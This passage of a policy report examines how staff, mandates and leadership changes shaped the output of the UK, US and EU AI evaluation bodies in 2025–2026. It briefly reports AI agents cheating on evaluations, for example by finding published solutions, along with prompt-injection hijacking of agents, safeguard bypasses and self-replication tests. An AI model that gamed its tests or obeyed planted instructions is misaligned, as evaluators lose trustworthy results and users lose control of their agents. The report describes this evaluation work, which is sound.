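The institute combined three methods, which need different skills. Automated benchmarks ask a model hundreds of questions to assess its abilities quickly, which is mostly a job for engineers. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work through realistic scenarios with the model. For uplift studies, the institute recruits people such as novices or computer science students.

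The institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covered the same five subjects. The best models could complete about half of a set of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself, success rates rose from 5 to 60 percent in two years. Testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, though some newer systems took hours instead of minutes. A third of the British people surveyed had used AI for emotional support or company in the previous year.

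The range of subjects fits a staff that includes security specialists and psychologists as well as engineers, but most of them joined after the government had set that range. Its plan of November 2023 already included dangerous capabilities, effects on society, the security of AI systems and loss of control, when the institute had only a small research team. The founding group of AI researchers and security officials around Ian Hogarth may have helped to write the plan. If so, the mandate partly reflects the expertise of those few people.

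The engineers' influence on the institute's methods is clearer. They built a testing platform called Inspect and released it for free, along with dozens of ready-made evaluations. The US centre now runs some of its tests on Inspect. This matches the report's earlier prediction that AI researchers would produce reusable tools, and the 2023 mandate did not require the institute to give its software away.

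### From one appointment to a study of political persuasion

The best-documented link between hiring and a publication is at UK AISI, where the neuroscientist Chris Summerfield arrived in early 2024. Kobi Hackenburg, who had already published research on whether language models could tailor political messages to individual voters, later joined him in working on societal impacts. In December 2025 they and eight co-authors published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* in *Science*. The institute features the study on its home page.

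The researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, and most then had a short conversation with a language model set up to change their minds. The researchers measured the effect by comparing these participants' later ratings with those of a control group. The experiments used 19 models and covered 707 political issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

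A conversation with an AI model moved opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a short message written by one. More than a third of the effect remained a month later. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51 percent, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added little. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the techniques that made models more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate.

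These are effects on people who had agreed to sit through a conversation. Voters who can close the window might be harder to reach.

Hackenburg's earlier research makes it likely that the staff's interests guided the institute's choice to study political persuasion, and to do so with randomised experiments on tens of thousands of people. The mandate explains why the institute studied society at all, but the 2023 plan also mentioned discrimination and psychological harm. Alternatively, ministers may have been worried about elections in 2024 and wanted such a study regardless of who worked there. Ilott and Leung did include the manipulation of populations among the dangers the institute existed to measure.

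The EU's code of practice also names harmful manipulation as a risk, though most of the people who drafted it were not psychologists. This suggests that the subject was already widely discussed, but the method was not. A team without behavioural scientists would probably have tested whether a model produced persuasive-looking text, which is much cheaper but gives a minister much less information.

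Psychologists could not have done the study alone either, because the experiments required people who could retrain language models. One author, Sid Black, had helped found EleutherAI, a group that builds open models. Several others worked at universities, including the psychologist Ben Tappin and the political scientist Helen Margetts. This fits the argument that a body needs a few experts of its own who know which outsiders to work with. It also means that nobody could have predicted the study from the institute's staff list alone.

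### What the US centre found in a Chinese model

NIST's list of the US centre's news includes five assessments of particular developers' models since the start of 2025, all of Chinese models. Two cover DeepSeek models, two cover Z.ai models and one covers Kimi K3. American models appear in these assessments only for comparison. The last joint pre-release test of an American model on the list dates from the end of 2024.

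NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of what the centre measures. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The centre ran it on servers it rented. It first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly, then tested four things.

The first was general ability. GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from six months earlier, and matched the best American models in mathematics. But it scored only 42 percent on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Companies cannot train their models on a private test, so this gap may reflect real ability better than the near-ties on public tests do.

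GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in cyber tests. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available points, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5.

The centre also tested resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent work for the attacker. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded. The centre's own attacks were more successful, though GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did.

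In the safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing an attack without a stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The biology test recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. Checking that takes a biologist, and the centre was advertising for one in the months before. The centre may have left this out because it lacked the right staff, or because it wanted to keep anything about correct answers out of a public document.

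The assessment also includes a short business profile of Z.ai, with its 2025 revenue ($105 million) and stock-market value (about $65 billion). A body with orders to track competition with China would have reason to collect these figures whoever worked there, though a purely technical team without such orders would have little reason to.

### How the staff's methods changed the answer

Two months earlier the centre had assessed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that the model was about level with American models released two months before it, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the gap at about eight months.

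The centre got its figure by estimating an ability θ*ᵢ* for each model *i* and a difficulty δ*ⱼ* for each task *j*. In its method, the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. The centre fitted these numbers to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, so it could compare models even if they had not all been tested on every benchmark. It then converted abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

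The DeepSeek assessment's central method, item response theory, comes from psychological testing. Sorting the centre's publications by topic would put the assessment under "capabilities" and hide the method's origin in social science.

The difference between two months and eight is also good evidence for Hogarth's argument that governments should not rely on companies' own results. DeepSeek had chosen which benchmarks to report. The centre committed to its set before seeing the scores, so it could not pick tests because DeepSeek had done badly on them. But it still chose the set, and it works for a government that wants American models to be ahead. It gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A minister worried only about hacking would weight them differently, and statistical skill cannot settle which weighting is right.

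The British and American bodies have reached similar conclusions about cyber ability. The US centre put GLM-5.2 about four months behind closed models, within the UK institute's range of four to seven months. The two bodies have quite different staff, but both employ people who know how to test hacking skills, which may be all that matters for such a narrow question. Their agreement is also less independent than it looks, because they share software and sometimes work together, as in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

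### When everyone tests the same model

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. On 17 September the US centre published an assessment of the model's cyber abilities and found it the most capable open-weight model in that field. Anthropic, which sells a competing product, published its own analysis twelve days later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) called the model's safeguards lax and warned that the model gave malicious users significantly more capability. Japan's institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

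A measurement agency, a company and a Japanese institute housed in a software and cybersecurity agency all studied the same thing within about six weeks. A powerful new model that anyone could download explains this much better than differences in staff do.

Another American topic counts against a simple link between a body's staff and the subjects it studies. In September 2025 the centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as American models did. Judging political claims is closer to political science than to engineering, but the centre's job adverts did not ask for that kind of expertise. According to a March 2026 NIST presentation, the Trump administration had told the centre in its AI Action Plan to publish evaluations of Chinese models for "talking points and censorship". The topic therefore came from an instruction,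 and the centre did the work with whatever expertise it had or could borrow.

Almost every project in that presentation is labelled with the matching item from the plan. The labels are weaker evidence that the mandate shaped the work than they seem, because some items are so broad that almost any project would fit. For example, the centre lists its work on hijacking under support for "the science of measuring and evaluating AI models", but it published its first hijacking experiments in January 2025, six months before the plan existed. The plan can't have caused that early work, so the staff's skills and interests, or the previous administration's priorities, probably did.

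### Cheating, uplift and guidance on measurement

The centre has also studied how AI agents cheat on evaluations to get higher scores. An agent might, for example, find a published solution to a puzzle it is supposed to solve by itself. If testers don't notice, they report a skill the model may not have. People usually discover cheating by running tests and reading through what the model did, so a body that bought its results from contractors might never see it. No mandate mentions cheating by name, so this is one of the better American examples of a topic that came from technical staff.

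Much of the centre's other output is advice on testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on draft practices meant to make results valid, transparent and reproducible. In another publication, NIST argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use. In a list of open questions, it points out that a developer may claim its system is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured only whether it answered maths problems correctly. Wallach and colleagues made the same complaint about machine-learning researchers.

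These publications fit the earlier prediction that measurement scientists would write definitions and pay more attention to uncertainty. But the centre is part of an agency that has specialised in measurement for more than a century, so the publications could reflect its host, its mandate or its likely staff. Moving the centre to an intelligence agency with the same staff would help to separate these causes, but that is unlikely to happen.

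The newest guidance is the draft on uplift of 24 November 2026, which is open for comment to NIST until 22 February 2027. The UK institute had been running uplift studies for at least two years by then. In July 2026 an international network of government bodies, NAAIMES, also described such studies in a best-practice document on the Singapore institute's website. NAAIMES (2026) compares people who have AI with a "status quo" such as the internet. A model that looks dangerous when its users are compared with people who have no help may look harmless when they are compared with people who have a search engine.

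The network has ten members, including Kenya and the EU, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. The network's guidance is therefore weak evidence about the staff of any one member.

*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) reports that in October the centre and two American security agencies published ten voluntary practices for AI companies to use in handling incidents while they train and test AI agents. Security expertise surely shaped the advice, but the summer's break-in at Hugging Face more likely explains its timing.

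### What a body with lawyers produces

The AI Office has not published test results comparable to those from the UK and US bodies. It has mainly produced the code of practice for general-purpose AI and formal requests to companies.

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company can follow it to show that it complies with the AI Act, or comply in some other way. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, whose makers must assess and reduce serious risks. The copyright chapter has no counterpart in the work of the British or American body. The Act itself requires companies to have a copyright policy, so the AI Office would have needed this chapter even if it employed no lawyers.

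Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio and legal scholars, led the drafting of the code, and more than 1,000 interested parties commented on it. The code is therefore better evidence of whom the Commission invited than of whom it employed.

The information requests are closer to the staff's own work. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the Office sent its first formal requests to makers of general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", though they were more complex than the title suggests. The phrase seems to come from EU competition law, where a "simple request" is the step before a binding order to hand over information.

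The Office expected companies to have worked out whether their models fell under the rules, prepared the documents and appointed a representative in the EU. It also asked makers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties, which include evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, found the change striking because the Office had been very cooperative until then. He also thought it had "done its homework".

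The Office's new powers explain its change of tone, because it had the same sort of staff before those powers took effect, although written demands are also what one would expect from lawyers. Staff may have had more effect on the quality of the questions. The Scientific Panel contributed to the later questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that the Office wanted technical help in writing them.

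### Topics by body, 2025–2026

In the table, "results" means that the body published at least one test or study of the topic between January 2025 and November 2026. "Guidance" means that it published advice but no results, and "rule" means that the EU's code includes an instruction for companies to deal with the topic. Joint publications count for each body involved. Plans, mandates and job adverts do not count. A dash means that no qualifying publication turned up, though one may exist.

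| Topic | UK institute | US centre | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Results | Results | Rule |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Results | Results | Rule |
| Autonomy and loss of control | Results | Guidance | Rule |
| Strength of safeguards | Results | Results | Rule |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Results | – | Rule |
| Emotional reliance on AI | Results | – | – |
| Political slant of Chinese models | – | Results | – |
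| How to test AI models | Guidance | Guidance | Guidance |
| Copyright | – | – | Rule |
| Fundamental rights | – | – | Rule, in general terms |
| Bias and discrimination | – | – | – |
| Effects on jobs | – | – | – |

The AI Office covers the most topics, though its evaluation unit has about a third as many people as the UK institute. Telling a company to assess a risk takes much less specialist labour than assessing it, so a body's wide range of rules is poor evidence that its staff have a wide range of expertise.

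Counting topics this way also hides how much work went into each. The American and British entries for chemical and biological misuse are both marked "results", but the American one is based largely on how often models answered sensitive questions, while the British one draws on several kinds of test.

### Bias, jobs and rights

All three bodies have published on cyber and biological risks, but no column lists any work on bias or jobs. Critics of narrow staffing predicted roughly this. Vallor and Luger, and later the participants in the US centre's listening session, expected technical and security staff to overlook harms that people already suffer.

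The Action Plan explains the American gap more directly. It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its main guidance on AI risk. Even a centre staffed by sociologists would have had trouble publishing a study of racial bias under that instruction. The centre's output is only part of what the agency does, since NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs a programme on the positive and negative impacts of AI in use.

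The plan does mention work, but its question is how much AI raises productivity, not who loses a job. The same economists could study both.

In Europe, the first draft of the code of practice, published in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks. The final version named only the four risks that later appeared on the Scientific Panel's agenda, and asked companies to consider fundamental rights more generally. The experts drafting the code had hardly changed. The Act may partly explain the difference, because it defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, and much weaker models can also discriminate. Companies also lobbied for a shorter code.

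The British gap is harder to explain, because the 2023 plan explicitly included discrimination and the institute employs people who could study it. Other British bodies may have seemed better placed to do that work. In 2024 the data-protection regulator audited AI recruitment tools and found that some let employers filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. The regulator could carry out the audit partly because it has legal powers over the firms, which the institute lacks.

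The shortage also exists outside government. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed published safety tests and found that most examined a model's output in isolation. Few looked at how people used a system or at its wider effects on society. The review came out before the government bodies had published much, and nobody seems to have done a similar review of the bodies' own work. Still, the 2023 review suggests that a government hiring from the existing pool of evaluators would have the same gap even if its managers had no preference for security topics.

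### What stays unpublished

Ilott and Leung said the UK institute could not release all its results, because they often contain sensitive material. The US centre shares results with American AI companies in confidence and passes findings from its national-security taskforce to other agencies. The centre's mandate covers unclassified evaluations, so other parts of the government presumably run the classified ones.

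The US also has an unpublished framework for deciding which frontier models companies can release. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to see the framework and that the government gave it 132 pages of records, which revealed very little. It is unclear how much of the framework the centre wrote.

Counting this unpublished work would probably make the bodies look more focused on security, because they have the most reason to withhold results about weapons and hacking and no such reason to withhold a study of bias in hiring. The published record may therefore exaggerate the share of effort that the UK institute puts into social questions, since it could publish its persuasion study in a journal but not much of its biology work.

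Jobs may be an exception. The labour-market forecasts mentioned in the UK institute's October 2025 advert were meant for senior decision makers, so there could be British work on the subject that only ministers have read. In Brussels, the companies' answers to the August requests will probably stay confidential too, unless the AI Office opens a formal case against one of them.

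## What happened when leaders, names and reporting lines changed

None of the leadership changes in London or Washington since 2024 isolates the effect of expertise. The table below shows what else changed around the time of each new leader, name or reporting line. A dash means no known change.

| Date | Body | People | Mandate | Superiors | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | US centre | Five leaders join | – | – | First $10 million announced shortly before |
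| January to July 2025 | US centre | Director leaves, NIST loses staff | New name, then new tasks | New president and commerce secretary | – |
| February 2025 | UK institute | Technical team growing fast | New name, some topics dropped | – | – |
| September 2025 | UK institute | Interim director from GCHQ | – | New technology secretary | – |
| April 2026 | US centre | AI researcher chosen as director, then replaced | – | Two White House officials reportedly invited to co-manage | – |
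| June 2026 | US centre | – | Other agencies get classified cyber testing | New NIST director at the end of the month | – |
| July to November 2026 | US centre | Director resigns, others leave | Another new name | Closer White House supervision | – |
| July to October 2026 | UK institute | New director | – | New prime minister, department broken up | £120 million promised |

The first row looks most useful, because little changed apart from the people. But the US centre was five months old in April 2024 and had little earlier work to compare with what came later.

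### A mixed leadership team in Washington

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, chose the centre's director and chief technology officer in February 2024. The five leaders she added in April came from very different fields, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

Only Paul Christiano, the new head of AI safety, was an AI researcher. He had run a team at OpenAI, pioneered a widely used way of training language models on human feedback, and started the evaluation group that became METR. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, was an anthropologist who had managed government research programmes on social science and AI. Rob Reich, a political scientist with a doctorate in the philosophy of education, joined from Stanford as senior adviser. Mark Latonero, who had studied the social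 impact of new technologies, came from the White House to lead international work. Mara Quintero Campbell, a lawyer by training, ran operations.

This was probably the most varied leadership that any of the three large bodies has had. But the department assigned testing to Christiano and told him to focus on capabilities that matter for national security. Reich's job was to bring in the views of civil society, and Russell's was to shape the centre's strategy and explain it to outsiders. This division of work made the social scientists more likely to affect who the centre talked to than what it tested.

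The little that is known fits this. The centre held its listening session with universities and civil-society groups in September 2024, and in November it hosted the first meeting of an international network of testing bodies in San Francisco. The tests it published from those months were of models that companies were about to release, and it ran them jointly with the UK institute. Participants in the listening session wanted anthropologists and linguists, who would have had about four months to influence test design before the government changed.

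### Did NIST staff revolt over Christiano?

Shortly before Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat reported that staff and scientists at NIST had threatened to resign over it. They reportedly objected to his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to humanity's distant future. They feared these views would compromise the centre's objectivity. VentureBeat also heard that Raimondo had chosen him herself and that the department had rushed his hiring.

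VentureBeat's report relied on "at least two" anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation. It did not make clear whether the sources worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. VentureBeat published it before Raimondo, Christiano or the centre's director had replied to its questions. No resignations over the appointment seem to have become public.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for tasks in Biden's executive order on AI, including work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. (His expertise was in testing AI models, so he would still have needed biologists and chemists to judge the models' answers.) But Kaushik understood why NIST's scientists might be apprehensive. They were used to methodical, well-grounded measurement, and the government now wanted a programme to evaluate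 what he called "hypothetical risks". He thought Raimondo should reconsider if NIST would lose its best scientists over the appointment.

If the report was right, NIST staff expected Christiano's background to change the work. There is little sign that it did, at least in the way they feared. He was still head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. During his time there, the centre went from testing American models before release and publishing the results to publishing assessments of Chinese models. It also published a good deal of fairly traditional measurement guidance. He held the same post under both presidents, so his background can't explain the shift.

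The critics may still have been right about him. He may have wanted to do more on speculative dangers and found that his superiors wouldn't allow it.

### Job cuts and a new name

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order soon after returning to office in January 2025, but this did not abolish the centre. NIST's director had left at the start of the year, and the centre's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February that she was leaving. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) described reports that the administration was about to fire up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees.

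The planned cuts applied to people still on probation, which usually lasts a year. Most of the centre's staff were on probation because the centre was so new, and Meyer thought the cuts might end it. The centre survived, but it is unclear how many people it lost, or how many of the leaders appointed in 2024 stayed besides Christiano. Firing people for being new would have affected engineers and social scientists alike. It would also have removed the outsiders the centre had just recruited, and left more of the work to people with long careers at NIST.

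In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a political reason for the new name. He said that censorship and regulation had operated for too long "under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He said the renamed centre would help American innovation while keeping commercial AI secure. The word "Standards" in the new name also matched a view he held before taking office. Meyer reported that Lutnick praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing and said he wanted light-touch standards for AI, like those in cybersecurity.

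A month later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed the centre to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The centre's earlier research on measurement and on the hijacking of AI agents continued. Between January and July, the president, the secretary and the centre's name had all changed, the centre had been given new tasks, and Kelly had left as director. The effect of Kelly's departure therefore can't be separated from the effects of the other changes.

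The change to CAISSI in September 2026 is easier to interpret, because it followed from Trump's order that every federal agency use the word "superintelligence", not from a decision about the centre's work. The change affected the vocabulary of the centre's documents, such as the November draft on "SI-driven uplift", but government evaluators had already studied that draft's subject for years. The 2025 name would probably have had as little effect without the Action Plan.

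### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre, but replaced him almost immediately. Mitchell reported that Burns was still being onboarded when the department picked someone else, while Transformer wrote that the White House removed him four days into the job.

The department thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk. None of these accounts mentions an objection to Burns's expertise. His case is good evidence that having worked for a particular company can disqualify an AI researcher,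 but he wasn't at the centre long enough to affect its work.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. The centre got an experienced science administrator instead of a machine-learning researcher in the same month and under the same mandate. The two men did not both do the job for a year, which limits what comparing them can show.

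By 5 May the centre had new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Fall had been director for only about two weeks, so others had probably done most of the negotiating, though a good administrator might well be better than a researcher at getting such agreements signed. Later that month the department removed the section describing the agreements from its website without explanation.

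The White House had also changed its mind about AI security since Anthropic built Mythos, a model the company held back because of its hacking abilities. In late April, the National Cyber Director's office met technology companies and trade groups to discuss such models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was also considering a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments. Companies had good reason to sign agreements with the government that spring, regardless of who ran the centre.

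Fall does not seem to have had much influence over the government's biggest decisions about AI models. Transformer reported that he had received a briefing on the technical capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, that the centre had apparently tested it, and that he held technical meetings with Anthropic. But the decision to impose export controls on Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, resulted from a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. Burns might have understood the models better, but the administration had removed him over his links to Anthropic and would hardly have trusted his advice about the company.

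The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that Fall had resigned after three months in the post. A department official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary. In April, however, the department had announced Fall as the centre's "next Director" without mentioning a time limit in the statement Mitchell quoted. The department expected to name a new director within weeks but had not done so by November.

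### When publication stopped, and when it started again

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented a new executive order. The pause reflected worries that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre would continue testing models internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story.

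In November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but the centre's publications contradict this.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | Centre publishes its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | Wall Street Journal reports the pause |
| 17 July | Centre publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2 |
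| 20 July | Commerce Department confirms Fall's resignation |
| 23 July | Centre and UK institute publish a joint assessment of Kimi K3 |
| 17 September | Centre publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 |
| October | Centre and two security agencies publish advice on incidents |
| 8 November | Associated Press reports that the centre has stopped publishing |
| 24 November | Centre publishes its draft on uplift |

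So the pause began by 9 June and had ended by 17 July, at least for Chinese models. If the instruction came after the executive order, the pause lasted at most about six weeks. CAISI (2026) finished the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it nine days later, so any approval process cannot have taken long. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on NIST's website within a week of that release.

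Outsiders would probably not have noticed the pause without the leak to the newspaper. The centre had already gone seven months between assessments of DeepSeek models, from the end of September 2025 to 1 May 2026.

The Associated Press may have meant something narrower. Its story also mentions reports on "how safely certain AI systems were performing", which could refer to American models. According to NIST's list, the centre has published nothing about American models since the end of 2024, so the June instruction cannot have started that gap.

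Political content is another gap. In an August letter, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, complained that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna (2026) also cited the Kimi K3 assessment, so he knew that the centre was still publishing other findings. The key findings on GLM-5.2 include nothing on censorship, whereas the September 2025 assessment of DeepSeek's models covered it in detail. Khanna wrote in one part of the letter that Fall had resigned and in another that the White House had reportedly ousted him.

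This case is odd because the Action Plan still told the centre to do this work. But the plan asked it to publish such evaluations only "as appropriate", so its superiors could withhold them. The people who could do the work may also have left.

The pause is the clearest American evidence of who controls publication. Fall was director when it began and when it ended, and Christiano was probably there throughout, so a change in the centre's leadership can't explain why it began or ended. Officials above the centre stopped publication, and presumably they or their colleagues allowed it to restart.

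Pressure from Congress may have helped. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, to let the centre publish as much as possible. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and praised the centre for showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones. The centre has since published three assessments, all of Chinese models. But the White House might have decided on its own that publishing weaknesses in a rival's models was harmless.

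The June executive order may matter more in the long run. According to Budd, it gave the Treasury secretary, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency the job of building a classified process to measure the cyber skills of advanced models. The head of the NSA decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

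This fits the earlier prediction that security specialists would hold back details. But the president's order made the process classified from the start, so machine-learning researchers working under it would have had to keep the same secrets.

The government is also secretive about how it tests models. In September the administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy, the non-profit that had sued for records of the voluntary testing framework. But Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

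### Would closer ties to the White House help or harm the centre?

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This matches the plan, reported in October, to move three senior officials there. According to Reuters, a White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In the same month, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his coordinator for AI.

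Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House might alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped that nonpartisan experts could carry out policy for the public's benefit. The worry about suppression is reasonable, since Cairncross helped to order the June pause and would now be one of the officials in charge.

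There is less evidence that anyone has altered results. The GLM-5.2 assessment, published after the White House had intervened, reported that a Chinese model was only about six months behind American ones overall, a finding that an administration editing the centre's work for political effect might have changed first.

Other people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Transformer likewise described the centre as having little say in decisions, despite having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, because neither officials nor companies had to listen to it. Transformer thought the UK institute had more influence across government. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister.

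But Leung took technical knowledge to the prime minister, while the American arrangement puts White House officials in charge of the technical staff. These arrangements could have quite different effects. If Lutnick did invite Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the centre in April, the centre had several months of closer contact with the White House before Transformer described it as sidelined.

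The centre's funding depends mostly on Congress. Transformer put it at about $15 million for 2026, made up of the usual $10 million and half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would raise the usual annual sum to $20 million, and the draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million. The new reporting line provides no money by itself, though White House backing might help such bills.

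The AI Security and Innovation Act would also write the centre's existing duties into law, which would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the centre. Transformer suggested that this stability might attract more talent. Three changes of leadership in four months are unlikely to have helped recruitment. The proposed move of three officials to the White House could also leave the centre with fewer experts, depending on who goes. Their names are not public, so they could be scientists or managers.

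### From "Safety" to "Security" in London

The British government renamed its institute in February 2025, four months before the American change. Days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign a declaration on responsible AI at a summit in Paris. Meyer reported that the institute would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and the spread of disinformation by AI.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time, presented the new name as a sign of a clearer focus on serious security risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office. Kyle said its work would not otherwise change, which is hard to reconcile with dropping topics that were in the government's 2023 plan.

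Work on AI's effects on people continued. In December 2025 the institute published its large study of political persuasion and its survey findings on emotional reliance on AI. In October 2026 it was still recruiting for its Human Influence team. The persuasion study also checked the accuracy of the models' claims, which is close to disinformation research. Staff could apparently keep studying such subjects if they treated them as manipulation, which sounds more like a security problem.

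The institute does not seem, however, to have published any tests of bias in 2025 or 2026. The government's decision to drop the subject explains this better than the existence of other British regulators or a lack of suitable staff. Chris Summerfield, who had joined to lead the work on societal impacts, stayed after the institute changed its name, and the same minister remained in charge for several months.

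This is a better comparison than any of the American renamings, but it has two weaknesses. The institute's technical team was growing fast at the time, so the balance of interests among the staff may have shifted too. It is also unclear how much work on bias the institute had done before February 2025. If it had done little, the announcement may only have confirmed a choice managers had already made.

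In the institute's next change of leadership, Adam Beaumont, a security specialist from GCHQ, became interim director in September 2025. Both December publications on social questions came out under him, as did the joint assessment of Kimi K3, although someone from an intelligence agency might be expected to publish less and to favour work on weapons and hacking. Researchers had probably started the persuasion study before he arrived, so he probably had little to do with the choice of subject, but he did not prevent its publication.

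His successor, Henry de Zoete, took the post in August 2026, too recently for his political background to show in the institute's research.

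## Staff from AI companies, access to models and independence

Evaluation bodies usually treat experience at an AI company as a qualification, although Collin Burns lost the top job at the US centre in April 2026, apparently because he had worked at Anthropic. People who have built frontier models know where to look for faults, and a company may be more willing to show an unreleased model to testers it knows. But those testers may also be lenient with former colleagues, or with a company they would like to join.

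### Moves in both directions

Geoffrey Irving joined the UK institute from Google DeepMind in April 2024 as a research director and later became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he announced that he was leaving for family reasons. He planned to start a non-profit research organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area and keep advising the institute. Jade Leung came to the institute from OpenAI. Markson (2025) reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* that she took over from Matt Clifford as the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025.

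The AI Office's early recruits, as Transformer reported, included one person from Google and one from the UK institute.

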